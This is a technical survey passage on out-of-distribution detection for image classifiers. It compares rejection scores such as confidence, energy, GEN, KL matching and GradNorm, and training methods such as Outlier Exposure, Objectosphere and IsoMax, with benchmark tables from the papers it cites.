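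Dividing the logits by a constant, the temperature, can also change how confidence ranks inputs. Developers often do this to make a network's probabilities match its accuracy. At a temperature of 8, C's confidence is 0.422 and D's is 0.362, so confidence now ranks C first. In *GEN*, Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023) expect monotone transformations of the logits to leave the AUROC of confidence, the largest logit and energy unchanged. Changing the temperature does leave the AUROC of the largest logit unchanged, but it can change the AUROC of confidence when there are three or more classes.

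### Energy on CIFAR-10

Liu and colleagues made energy a standard rejection score in 2020. They trained one network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and used it to compare energy with confidence on six sets of unknown images.

| Unknown images | FPR95, confidence | FPR95, energy | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 56.03 | 33.68 | 89.83 | 92.62 |
| Places365 | 59.48 | 40.14 | 88.20 | 89.89 |
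| Textures | 59.28 | 52.79 | 88.50 | 85.22 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 48.49 | 35.59 | 91.89 | 90.96 |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.80 | 8.26 | 95.65 | 98.35 |
| LSUN, resized | 52.15 | 27.58 | 91.37 | 94.24 |
| Average | 51.04 | 33.01 | 90.90 | 91.88 |

The average FPR95 fell by 18 points, but the average AUROC rose by only one. On textures and house numbers, energy had a better FPR95 than confidence but a worse AUROC. Energy must therefore have done worse at some thresholds stricter than the one FPR95 uses, so a developer who is willing to reject more than 5% of known inputs might do better with confidence on those images.

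The gain was smaller with the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, where the average FPR95 fell from 80.41 to 73.60. On house numbers, FPR95 rose slightly, from 84.59 to 85.82. A score based on Mahalanobis distance, which also uses statistics of the training images, had a much lower average FPR95 with CIFAR-100, at 54.04.

Liu and colleagues compared confidence with $-F$ on two images. The network's confidence was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a house number, while $-F$ was 11.19 and 7.11. With a temperature $T$, their formula becomes $-F_T = T\ln\sum_c e^{l_c/T}$. This approaches the largest logit as $T$ goes to zero and, apart from a term that is the same for every input, the mean logit as $T$ grows. Raising $T$ from 1 to 1,000 made FPR95 worse, so they recommended leaving $T$ at 1.

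### Whether energy measures how common an input is

Liu and colleagues also made the stronger claim that energy is "provably aligned with the density of inputs". If so, $-F$ would estimate $p_I$, the density of known inputs, which is one of the two densities in the optimal rule's ratio $g$.

The claim starts from a definition. Any classifier's logits can define a density over inputs,

$$\ln p(x) = -F(x) - \ln Z,$$

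where $Z$ is whatever number makes the density integrate to 1. Since $Z$ is the same for every input, $-F$ ranks inputs by this density. But that only shows that energy agrees with a density computed from energy. The claim needs the computed density to resemble the one that produced the training images.

Ordinary training doesn't ensure this. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), which introduced this reading of the logits, points out that adding the same constant to all of an input's logits doesn't affect a typical classifier but changes $\ln p(x)$. Because the constant can differ between inputs, two networks could make identical predictions and have identical training losses while ranking inputs in opposite orders by energy.

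Liu and colleagues also argued that training pushes energy down on known inputs. This is partly true. If one training step of size $\eta$ could move the logits freely, it would change $F$ by about

$$-\eta\Bigl(p_y - \sum_c p_c^2\Bigr),$$

where $y$ is the true class. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum of squares is 0.54. If the true class is the one with probability 0.7, $F$ falls. If it is the one with 0.2, $F$ rises. In general, $F$ never rises when the network already ranks the true class first, so training does tend to lower the energy of correctly classified examples. But the loss has no term that raises it for other inputs, and a letter that shares strokes with the digits may get a lower energy too. Developers can add such a term by training on auxiliary outliers, as Liu and colleagues also did.

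Energy, like confidence, makes an input look more like a known class as its features move farther into open space. When the last layer has no constant term, doubling the features of the image with logits 1.95, 0.69 and 0 raises $-F$ from 2.30 to 3.99, and tripling them raises it to 5.86. A density over an unbounded feature space could not keep rising like this, because it has to integrate to 1.

The strongest empirical evidence against the density explanation is in the 2020 paper itself. One of its comparisons includes JEM, the network from *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, whose training does try to make the logits represent a density. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the AUROCs were:

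| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, confidence | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary classifier, energy | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

JEM's density did worse than its confidence on all three datasets. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that densities from deep generative models are unreliable for this task. If an ordinary classifier's energy works better than these explicit densities, it is probably not because the energy estimates density accurately.

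Later papers are more cautious. *AutoCLIP* (2023) notes that the density reading works best for classifiers trained to have low energy on the data and high energy elsewhere. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) says that theoretical understanding of such scores, including energy, is largely lacking. In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) applied the energy formula to the hidden layers of a CIFAR-10 network. Some of the layers that best separated known from unknown images gave the unknown images lower energy. Although this result doesn't concern the logits, it shows that whether the formula gives unknown images higher or lower energy depends on how training shaped its inputs.

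It seems best to treat $-F$ as a measure of the total evidence for the known classes. This measure is often useful, but a developer should check it on unknown inputs before relying on it.

### Many similar classes

A confidence threshold can wrongly reject known classes when they resemble each other, as many of ImageNet's thousand classes do. As with image C, a network may recognise a photograph as a dog but divide its probability among several breeds. The threshold then rejects a familiar animal because its exact breed is uncertain.

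Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed using the largest logit instead of confidence because it doesn't fall when a second class also has a high logit. On CIFAR-10 this made almost no difference, with an average AUROC of 90.22 against 90.08 for confidence. The AUROC rose from 85.2 to 87.2 with ImageNet as the known data, and from 76.0 to 85.8 with Places365, a set of 365 kinds of scene.

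The same paper tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Where a road meets a pavement, the probability passes from one class to the other and confidence drops along the edge, causing false alarms. The largest logit can stay at the same level while the leading class changes. For a set of simulated streets with inserted foreign objects, Hendrycks and colleagues chose thresholds that caught 95% of the anomalous pixels. The share of ordinary pixels flagged by mistake was 33.7% with confidence and 26.5% with the largest logit. (They call this figure FPR95, although it counts false rejections at a fixed detection rate, the reverse of the usual definition in this field.)

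The largest logit also works as a score for networks that can give several labels at once, such as "person" and "bicycle" for the same photograph. A softmax does not apply to these networks because they have no single distribution over classes. Applying one to the logits of such a network anyway, to use confidence as the score, lowered the AUROC by 19.6 points on the MS-COCO photographs.

### Generalised entropy and Rényi entropy

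Entropy can be adapted to many classes as well. In *GEN*, Liu, Lochman and Zach replace Shannon entropy with

$$G_\gamma(p) = \sum_c p_c^{\gamma}(1-p_c)^{\gamma}, \qquad 0<\gamma<1,$$

and reject inputs for which it is high. They show that minus a generalised entropy of this kind is, up to a constant, a measure of distance from the uniform distribution. This extends the link between Shannon entropy and $D(p\,\|\,u)$.

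The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much small probabilities count. In Shannon entropy, a class with probability 0.5 contributes 0.347 and one with probability 0.001 contributes 0.007. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the contributions are 0.87 and 0.50. A prediction that spreads a little probability over many classes therefore scores much worse than one that spreads it over a few, even if both have the same confidence.

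This sensitivity becomes a problem when there are a thousand classes. Suppose 900 of them have probabilities of one in a million. With $\gamma = 0.1$, each contributes about 0.25 to the score, for a total of about 226. If their probabilities fell to one in ten million, that total would drop by about 46, although less than a thousandth of the probability had moved. Random variation in these tiny probabilities could then determine which inputs the system rejects. Liu, Lochman and Zach avoid this by summing over only the most probable classes. For ImageNet, they found that the top 100 classes and $\gamma = 0.1$ worked well.

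GEN is also closer to $D(u\,\|\,p)$ than it looks. When $\gamma$ is very small, each term is roughly

$$1 + \gamma\ln p_c + \gamma\ln(1-p_c).$$

Summed over all classes, the middle term ranks inputs exactly as $D(u\,\|\,p)$ does, and therefore as energy does when the logits have zero mean. The last term favours confident predictions. This approximation is rough at $\gamma = 0.1$, and the truncation then removes the smallest probabilities, the part of $D(u\,\|\,p)$ most sensitive to noise.

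Liu, Lochman and Zach tested the score on six networks trained on ImageNet, with four sets of unknown images. These are the average AUROCs for two of the networks, BiT and Swin, and for the other four together:

| Score | BiT | Swin | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 76.97 | 87.58 | 81.19 |
| Largest logit | 78.44 | 88.42 | 81.07 |
| Energy | 77.44 | 87.81 | 78.81 |
| Shannon entropy | 78.61 | 89.60 | 82.59 |
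| GEN | 80.00 | 91.46 | 85.75 |

GEN had the highest average in each column, and Shannon entropy beat energy in all three. On the vision transformer ViT, energy had a higher AUROC than GEN (94.89 against 94.31), although the paper reports that GEN had the best AUROC on every architecture among methods that need no training data. On BiT, GEN's FPR95 was also slightly worse than that of confidence, at 81.00 against 78.69. Tuning $\gamma$ and the number of classes on the test images could have inflated GEN's results, so the researchers also tested it on two unseen datasets, SUN and Places, where it again led the comparable methods.

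Rényi entropy is an older family, with an exponent $\alpha$:

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln\sum_c p_c^{\alpha}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, Rényi entropy becomes Shannon entropy. At $\alpha = 2$ it is called collision entropy and equals $-\ln\sum_c p_c^2$, where the sum is the probability that two labels drawn independently from $p$ are the same. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, it approaches $-\ln\max_c p_c$, which ranks inputs exactly as confidence does. Increasing $\alpha$ from 1 therefore gives a continuous range of scores between Shannon entropy and confidence.

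The ranking of images C and D changes between $\alpha = 4$ and $\alpha = 5$. Their collision entropies are 0.69 and 0.86, so C is more acceptable, as with Shannon entropy. C is still more acceptable at $\alpha = 4$, where the values are 0.69 and 0.72. At $\alpha = 5$ the values are 0.693 and 0.686, so D is more acceptable, as with confidence.

With many classes, a value of $\alpha$ above 1 makes the tail almost irrelevant. A class with probability 0.001 adds only one millionth to the sum in collision entropy. A value below 1 magnifies the tail, as a small $\gamma$ does, and would call for the same kind of truncation. The right $\alpha$ depends on whether the small probabilities contain useful information. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) included Rényi and collision entropy among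 its scores and found that the best score for unknown inputs varied with the geometry of the network's learned features.

### KL matching

All the entropies above stay the same when two classes swap probabilities, so they don't depend on which classes the network confuses. KL matching, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in the same paper as the largest-logit score, uses that information.

The method needs a set of known images, though not their labels. It groups the images by the class the network predicts and averages the softmax outputs within each group. The average for class $k$, written $d_k$, is a template of what a typical prediction of that class looks like. The score for a new input is

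$$\min_k D(p\,\|\,d_k),$$

and the developer rejects the input when this is high. The direction is the reverse of the earlier divergences. An output close to uniform is suspicious, whereas an output close to a template is acceptable.

Suppose the digit network often gives 7 a substantial probability on images of a 1, so that its template for 1 is 0.6 for 1, 0.3 for 7 and 0.1 for 4. Its templates for 7 and 4 put most of their probability on their own digit. A new image whose probabilities match the template for 1 exactly has a score of 0, although its confidence is only 0.6. An image with 0.6 for 1, 0.1 for 7 and 0.3 for 4 has the same confidence and entropy, but its score is 0.22 because the network usually gives 4 little probability on images of a 1.

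KL matching rejects predictions that are unusual for their class, including, oddly, those that are unusually certain. For example, an unusually clear 1, with a probability close to 1, has a score of about $\ln(1/0.6) = 0.51$, which is worse than either of the other two.

In the original tests, KL matching had an average AUROC of 88.7 on ImageNet, compared with 87.2 for the largest logit, and both had 85.8 on Places365. KL matching's lead on ImageNet depended on artificial images. Three of the six unknown datasets were random noise or computer-generated blobs, and on the blobs KL matching scored 99 and the largest logit 79. On the three sets of photographs, the largest logit averaged 82.3 and KL matching 81.0. Hendrycks and colleagues used the largest logit for the rest of their experiments because it performed similarly and needed less data.

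KL matching had mixed results in later tests on ImageNet. Liu, Lochman and Zach measured an AUROC of 83.39 for it on BiT, above GEN's 80.00, but 88.80 on Swin, below GEN's 91.46. It also has trouble with unknown classes that resemble known ones. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that its FPR95 was 38.51 on photographs from iNaturalist and 84.72 on SSB-hard, a set of classes chosen for their similarity to ImageNet's.

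The method can also require too much computation when there are many classes. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) points out that, with $K$ classes, every new input must be compared with $K$ templates of $K$ numbers each. This means a manageable one million numbers per input for a thousand classes, but 400 million for 20,000 classes.

### GradNorm

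*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) describes GradNorm, which rejects an input if the divergence $D(u\,\|\,p)$ responds only weakly to small changes in the network's weights. GradNorm measures this response by summing the absolute values of the divergence's gradient with respect to the last layer's weights.

For that layer the gradient has a simple form. The derivative of $D(u\,\|\,p)$ with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $p_c - 1/K$. A weight that connects feature $h_j$ to class $c$ multiplies that feature, so its derivative is $(p_c - 1/K)\,h_j$. Summing the absolute values gives

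$$\Bigl(\sum_j |h_j|\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_c \bigl|p_c - \tfrac1K\bigr|\Bigr).$$

The score is therefore the size of the features multiplied by a distance between the softmax output and the uniform distribution. Computing it requires no backpropagation, and the formula no longer contains the KL divergence. The distance is 1.33 for images A and B, 0.67 for C and 0.49 for D, the same order that entropy gives.

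For confident predictions, the score depends mostly on the size of the features. With a thousand classes, the distance cannot exceed 1.998. If the remaining probability is spread evenly, the distance is already 1.80 at a confidence of 0.9 and 1.98 at 0.99. Differences in confidence above 0.9 therefore change the score by about 10%, and feature size can easily vary by more than that.

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a BiT network trained on ImageNet, with unknown images from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. Its average FPR95 was 54.70, against 71.03 for energy and 76.96 for confidence, and its AUROC was 86.31, against 82.74 and 79.29. On DenseNet-121, GradNorm also improved on energy, with an FPR95 of 41.00 against 51.29. Using the gradients of all the layers instead of the last layer alone raised the FPR95 on the BiT network to 69.35. When they replaced the uniform target with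 the predicted class, known inputs had the smaller gradients, and the score separated known from unknown inputs much less well, even with its sign reversed to allow for this.

The method depends on known inputs having larger gradients than unknown ones, a hypothesis that Huang and colleagues support with experiments. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) describes the reason as still unclear. The hypothesis fails on some networks. Liu, Lochman and Zach measured an AUROC for GradNorm of 41.68 on Swin and 32.05 on DeiT, both transformers. These values are below 50, so GradNorm tended to rank unknown images as more acceptable than known ones. Shannon entropy had an AUROC of 89.60 on the same Swin network, so its softmax outputs did separate the two groups. The reversal therefore probably came from the other factor, with unknown images producing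 larger features than known ones. Liu, Lochman and Zach suggest that GradNorm's good results on BiT may depend on the particular network or on its lower accuracy. The BiT network in the original experiments classified 75.19% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 81.30% for the version Liu, Lochman and Zach used. On their version, GradNorm's AUROC was 73.42, below the 76.97 of plain confidence, though its FPR95 was still better.

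## Training the classifier to be uncertain about unknown classes

Ordinary training does not train a network to be uncertain about unknown classes such as letters, but a developer who has auxiliary outliers can add a loss term that does. Methods differ in the output they train the network to give on outliers, which determines the score the developer should threshold afterwards.

### The Entropic Open-Set loss

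Dhamija and colleagues kept the ordinary loss for digits and added a second one for letters:

- a known input of class $y$ has the loss $-\ln p_y$;
- an auxiliary outlier has the loss $-\frac1K\sum_c \ln p_c$.

They called the combination the Entropic Open-Set loss. The network gets no extra output for unknown classes. The loss on an outlier is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution $u$ to the softmax output $p$, and it splits into two parts:

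$$-\frac1K\sum_c \ln p_c = D(u\,\|\,p) + \ln K.$$

Only the KL divergence depends on the network, and it is zero only when every class has probability $1/K$.

Minimising the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution $u$ to the classifier's output $p$ minimises $D(u\,\|\,p)$, whereas maximising the entropy of $p$ minimises $D(p\,\|\,u)$. Both divergences are smallest when $p$ is uniform, which is why *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2020) calls the uniform cross-entropy "equivalent" to maximising entropy. However, the two losses train the network very differently when its output for an outlier starts far from uniform.

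### Gradients on a confidently misread outlier

For the uniform cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the logit of class $c$ is

$$p_c - \frac1K.$$

For a loss equal to minus the entropy, it is

$$p_c\,\bigl(\ln p_c + H(p)\bigr).$$

The last two columns give the gradient on the logit for 1 as the network with only the classes 1, 7 and 4 classifies a letter as a 1 with increasing certainty. Training lowers this logit.

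| Logits of the letter | Confidence | Uniform cross-entropy | Entropy maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.576 | 0.243 | 0.244 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.787 | 0.454 | 0.335 |
| (4, 0, 0) | 0.965 | 0.631 | 0.136 |
| (8, 0, 0) | 0.9993 | 0.666 | 0.005 |

The two losses behave almost identically when the output is nearly uniform. On the most confident mistake, the uniform cross-entropy has a gradient about 124 times larger. Entropy is nearly flat there, because $\ln p_c + H(p)$ is close to zero for the leading class and $p_c$ is close to zero for the others. The uniform cross-entropy includes the logarithms of the other classes' small probabilities, so it keeps growing as they shrink.

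This matters most when a developer fine-tunes a classifier after ordinary training, because the classifier is already confident about many outliers. With direct entropy maximisation, it would learn least from the outliers it is most likely to accept. An optimiser that rescales gradients can compensate if all the gradients are small, but not if a few mild outliers dominate the batch. A developer following a paper that describes its method as maximising entropy should therefore check which formula the paper's code uses.

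A drawback of the strong gradient is that known classes need to be removed from the auxiliary data. If a digit is left among the letters, the uniform cross-entropy produces a nearly full-strength gradient away from its correct label.

### The output that minimises the loss

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what a perfectly trained network would output under this loss. Let $\lambda$ be the weight on the outlier term, and let $g(x)$ be the density ratio from the optimal rule, with the auxiliary outliers standing in for the unknown inputs. The ideal output for class $y$ is

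$$w(x)\,p_I(y\mid x) + \frac{1-w(x)}{K}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{1}{1+\lambda\,g(x)}.$$

The classifier's ideal output for an input is a weighted average of the two training targets, which are the true class probabilities and the uniform distribution. The more common the input is among the outliers, the closer this output is to uniform.

The two inputs in the earlier example had density ratios of 1 and 2, but an ordinary classifier could not separate them because both had a 98% clear label. With three classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, this training makes their ideal confidences 0.764 and 0.657, so a threshold between these values can accept the first input and reject the second.

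The link to the optimal rule is closer than this example suggests. If every wrong label costs the same, the ideal confidence is at least $\theta$ exactly when

$$r(x) + \lambda\Bigl(\theta - \frac1K\Bigr)g(x) \;\le\; 1-\theta.$$

This has the form of the rule that Franc and colleagues derived, with a rejection cost of $1-\theta$. For three classes, setting the confidence threshold $\theta$ to 0.8 and $\lambda$ to 0.24 would reproduce their worked example, which had a rejection cost of 0.2 and a weight of 0.111 on $g$. A confidence threshold can therefore be optimal, provided the training includes outliers distributed like the unknown inputs.

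Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that this confidence does not rank inputs purely by how likely they are to be known. Such a ranking would be best if the only aim were to separate known inputs from unknown ones, but the difference is useful in open-set recognition, where mislabelling a known input also counts as an error. Their result assumes unlimited data and a network that reaches the minimum of the loss, and they warn that convergence can be extremely slow. The formula also leaves the confidence undefined where neither known inputs nor auxiliary outliers occur, so the network's output there depends on how it generalises.

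### Shrinking the features of outliers

Dhamija and colleagues noticed that an ordinary digit network already produced shorter feature vectors for unknown characters than for digits, with mean lengths of about 32 and 95. Their second loss, Objectosphere, widens this gap. If $h$ is the vector of features that the last layer turns into logits, Objectosphere adds these penalties to the Entropic Open-Set loss:

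- for a known input, $\beta\,\max(\xi - \|h\|,\,0)^2$, which is positive when the vector is shorter than $\xi$;
- for an auxiliary outlier, $\beta\,\|h\|^2$.

The proof that this works assumes a last layer without constant terms. When $h$ is zero, every logit is zero, so the softmax is uniform and the outlier loss is at its minimum. A long feature vector at right angles to every class's weight vector also gives logits of zero, but a small change to it could make the network confident again. Adding $\|h\|^2$ to the loss removes these solutions, because only $h = 0$ minimises both terms. The proof covers one training outlier whose features can take any value. It doesn't show that training reaches this point, or that an unseen character will end up near it.

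Zero features also determine the free energy, which uniform cross-entropy alone does not. With all logits at zero, $-F$ is $\ln K$, or 2.303 for ten classes.

### Results on digits and photographs

The digit experiment used Latin letters from the NIST collection as auxiliary outliers and a network with only two features. The Entropic Open-Set loss raised the mean entropy on Devanagari characters from 0.318 to 1.984 nats, but on digits only from 0.015 to 0.050. Objectosphere raised the mean on the characters slightly further, to 2.031.

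The second experiment used a larger network, ResNet-18, to classify the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Dhamija and colleagues used half of the broad categories of CIFAR-100 as outliers for training and the other half as unknown classes for testing. They also tested on house numbers from SVHN. The table gives the correct classification rate at a false acceptance rate of 1%. "Background class" means an extra output trained on the same outliers.

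| Known classes, unknown inputs | Ordinary training | Background class | Entropic Open-Set | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Devanagari | 0.078 | 0.753 | 0.958 | 0.966 |
| Digits, letters in varied fonts (NotMNIST) | 0.495 | 0.907 | 0.952 | 0.956 |
| Digits, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.929 | 0.973 | 0.980 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10, other half of CIFAR-100 | 0.234 | 0.343 | 0.350 | 0.360 |
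| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.460 | 0.480 | 0.428 | 0.507 |

The improvement on Devanagari is very large, but the results on photographs are weaker. On the held-out half of CIFAR-100, the entropic loss still rejected or mislabelled nearly two thirds of the known images at this false acceptance rate. On house numbers, it did worse than ordinary training by 0.03. The training outliers were photographs of animals, plants and objects, which may have taught the network little about house numbers. The difference could also come from random initialisation, since the table gives no measure of spread and the researchers saw initialisation change which of their two losses did better on the digit network.

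Multiplying the Objectosphere network's confidence by the length of its feature vector gave the best results on photographs (0.433 on CIFAR-100 and 0.545 on house numbers), so the feature length held information that the softmax output had lost.

The results also cast doubt on whether training for uncertainty is generally better than adding a background class. Dhamija and colleagues object that a background class forces all unknown inputs into one region of the feature space. This is a severe restriction when there are only two features, and uncertainty training led by 0.205 on Devanagari. With the 1,024 features of ResNet-18, its lead shrank to 0.007 on CIFAR-100, and the background class did better on house numbers. In theory, a background class trained on the same outliers learns the same density ratio, and Bitterwolf and colleagues report that these methods perform similarly when trained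 identically.

A background class can even coincide with an energy score. In an older version, by Matan and colleagues, the extra output has a fixed logit $\alpha$. Its probability is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-F-\alpha}},$$

which depends only on the free energy, so a threshold on it is an energy threshold.

### Outlier Exposure

In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used the same uniform cross-entropy with a much larger and more varied set of outliers. The outliers for classifiers of CIFAR images and house numbers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. They fine-tuned trained networks for ten epochs with $\lambda = 0.5$, a weight chosen to have a negligible effect on accuracy.

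They then applied a confidence threshold to datasets they had not used for training or tuning. The false rejection rate below is the share of known inputs rejected when the threshold is set to reject 95% of unknown inputs.

| Known classes | AUROC before | AUROC after | False rejection rate before | False rejection rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.0 | 100.0 | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
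| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 | 66.5 | 90.6 | 63.5% | 28.2% |

These figures are averages over ten runs. The gains also extend to text. Fine-tuning a classifier of newsgroup posts with Wikipedia sentences as outliers raised its AUROC from 82.7 to 97.7. The house-number classifier learned to reject emojis and letters on street signs, although the outliers used in its training were natural images.

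The uniform target assumes that the known classes are about equally common. When they are not, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest training the network's output on outliers to match the class frequencies. The network would then output those frequencies for an unfamiliar input, with entropy below the maximum. If nine in ten training images were 1s, the target output for an outlier would have a confidence of 0.9, and a confidence threshold below 0.9 would accept it.

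### Training the energy directly

Liu and colleagues instead trained the free energy to be low on known inputs and high on outliers. To the ordinary loss they added 0.1 times the sum of two averages:

- over known inputs, $\max(0,\,F(x)-m_{in})^2$;
- over auxiliary outliers, $\max(0,\,m_{out}-F(x))^2$.

For CIFAR-10 the best margins were $m_{in}=-23$ and $m_{out}=-5$. Training therefore pushes $-F$ above 23 on known images and below 5 on outliers. (The main text of the paper lists the candidate values for the two margins the wrong way round, but its appendix has them right.)

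Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to give outliers uniform probabilities but doesn't constrain their energy, while energy training constrains their energy but not their probabilities. An outlier with logits of (20, 20, 20) has the lowest possible cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, but its $-F$ is 21.1, so an energy threshold might accept it. An outlier with logits of (4, 0, 0) has a $-F$ of 4.04 and incurs no energy penalty, but its confidence is 0.965, so a confidence threshold might accept it. A developer should therefore threshold confidence or entropy after Outlier Exposure, and energy after energy training.

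Energy training can also lower the overall level of the logits on outliers, because the gradient of the energy penalty on an outlier is proportional to $p_c$ and pushes the mean logit down. The gradient of the uniform cross-entropy, $p_c - 1/K$, sums to zero over the classes, so it doesn't directly change the mean logit.

Bitterwolf and colleagues show that ideal energy training gives the same class probabilities as an ordinary classifier, while $-F$ depends only on the density ratio. With the CIFAR-10 margins, $-F$ goes from 23 for inputs that are certainly known to 5 for inputs that are certainly outliers. Doubt between two known classes doesn't affect $-F$, so a developer who also wants to limit mislabelling should threshold energy and confidence together.

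When Liu and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers without fine-tuning, the average FPR95 was 51.04% using confidence and 33.01% using energy. It was 8.53% after Outlier Exposure and 3.32% after energy training. With CIFAR-100, it was 58.10% after Outlier Exposure and 47.55% after energy training. Fine-tuning changed the classification error by less than 0.6 percentage points in every case.

The difference between the two losses is weaker evidence for energy training than it appears. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model once, with a fixed random seed, and chose the energy margins from twelve combinations. On CIFAR-100, more than half of the gap comes from house numbers, where FPR95 was 65.91 with Outlier Exposure and 28.97 with energy training. On the other five datasets, energy training was better by about five points on average. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the methods perform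 similarly under identical training, so the auxiliary outliers probably matter more than the choice between these losses. Even with those outliers, Outlier Exposure did not beat the Mahalanobis score on CIFAR-100, which had an average FPR95 of 54.04 on the original network.

### High entropy in the wrong places

A loss that raises entropy on outliers may not keep it low on every known input. Chan and colleagues encountered this problem in road scenes, where a network labels each pixel and must detect objects such as lost cargo. They took a network trained on Cityscapes street scenes and retrained it with the uniform cross-entropy on everyday COCO photographs that contained no Cityscapes classes. They then thresholded each pixel's entropy.

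The training reduced the share of ordinary pixels flagged by mistake from 35% to 9% on the LostAndFound dataset, with the threshold set to catch 95% of the pixels on unknown road objects. The standard measure of how well the network outlines known classes fell only from 0.90 to 0.89. The same training lowered a weaker network's score more, from 0.80 to 0.76.

Counting whole objects gives a different result. Chan and colleagues grouped neighbouring high-entropy pixels into detections and divided the entropy by its maximum, so thresholds lie between 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0.5, retraining reduced the number of missed objects from 662 to 415 but increased false detections from 809 to 1,215. The best F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, was 0.69 before and after retraining.

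Chan and colleagues therefore added a second classifier, a logistic regression that uses the size, shape and entropy of each detection to discard false ones. The best original network made 1,242 errors on its own, 714 with the second classifier, and 598 with retraining as well, so most of the reduction came from the second classifier. They fitted this classifier to labelled detections from LostAndFound, leaving out one at a time for testing, so it had already learned from the kind of objects it was supposed to assess.

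### IsoMax and high entropy without outliers

*Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes IsoMax, a loss that raises the entropy of the output without auxiliary outliers. The network learns a point in the feature space, called a prototype, for each class. The logit of a class is minus the distance from the input's features to that class's prototype. IsoMax multiplies every logit by 10 during training but not at test time.

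Suppose a digit lies at distances of 1, 2 and 2 from three prototypes. During training its logits are −10, −20 and −20, which give a confidence of 0.9999 and almost no loss. At test time the logits are −1, −2 and −2. The label stays the same, but the confidence falls to 0.576 and the entropy rises to 0.975, close to the maximum of 1.099.

This raises the entropy of known inputs too, so high entropy alone cannot explain why the method works. Dividing any network's logits by a thousand would bring every output close to uniform without teaching the network anything about unknown classes. Rejection depends on unknown inputs having higher entropy than known ones, and the loss has no term that ensures this. The table shows FPR95 for a DenseNet, another kind of image network, after ordinary training and after training with IsoMax.

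| Known classes, unknown inputs | Ordinary, confidence | Ordinary, entropy | IsoMax, confidence | IsoMax, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 67.8 | 66.8 | 35.5 | 23.0 |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN scenes | 35.1 | 30.5 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 79.4 | 75.1 | 72.5 | 76.6 |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN scenes | 81.2 | 75.6 | 51.1 | 37.0 |

IsoMax helped a great deal in three of the four cases, with almost no change in accuracy. With CIFAR-100 and house numbers, its entropy had a slightly worse FPR95 than the ordinary network's but a better AUROC (88.6 against 81.9).

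Two further experiments show that using distances and removing the factor of 10 at test time both contribute to the gains. Replacing ordinary logits with distances improved rejection even without the factor, when the mean entropy was still low. Keeping the factor at test time eliminated the strong results. Removing it is the same as using a temperature of 10, which can change how these scores rank inputs.

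Distances also limit how confident the network can become in open space. The difference between an input's distances to two prototypes can't exceed the distance between those prototypes, however far away the input is. But entropy can still fail to distinguish a distant input from a known one. With two prototypes, a point far beyond the first, on the line through both, has exactly the same entropy as a point on the first prototype. The distance to the nearest prototype would distinguish these two points, as would the free energy.

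The journal version of *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* explains that IsoMax aims for the highest possible entropy, not calibrated probabilities. A developer who uses IsoMax therefore cannot read a confidence of 0.576 as a 57.6% chance of being right, or use Chow's rule to set a threshold from the cost of rejection.

### Choosing the outliers

Dhamija and colleagues found that training a digit network to reject NIST letters also helped it reject CIFAR photographs, but training it to reject CIFAR photographs did not help it reject letters. Letters are made of strokes, like digits, so the network has to learn finer differences to reject them. It can reject photographs using cruder differences, such as colour or texture, which don't help with letters.

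Outliers close to the known classes are therefore valuable, but they may cover only some of the unknown inputs the classifier will receive. Hendrycks and colleagues instead used varied outliers and found that a small fraction of their large image collection was enough. Artificial outliers made by distorting images with noise failed because the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at rejecting anything else. Outliers can also be too specific to one dataset. Chan and colleagues report that networks trained on the unlabelled objects in Cityscapes failed to generalise to the unknown objects in their two test sets.

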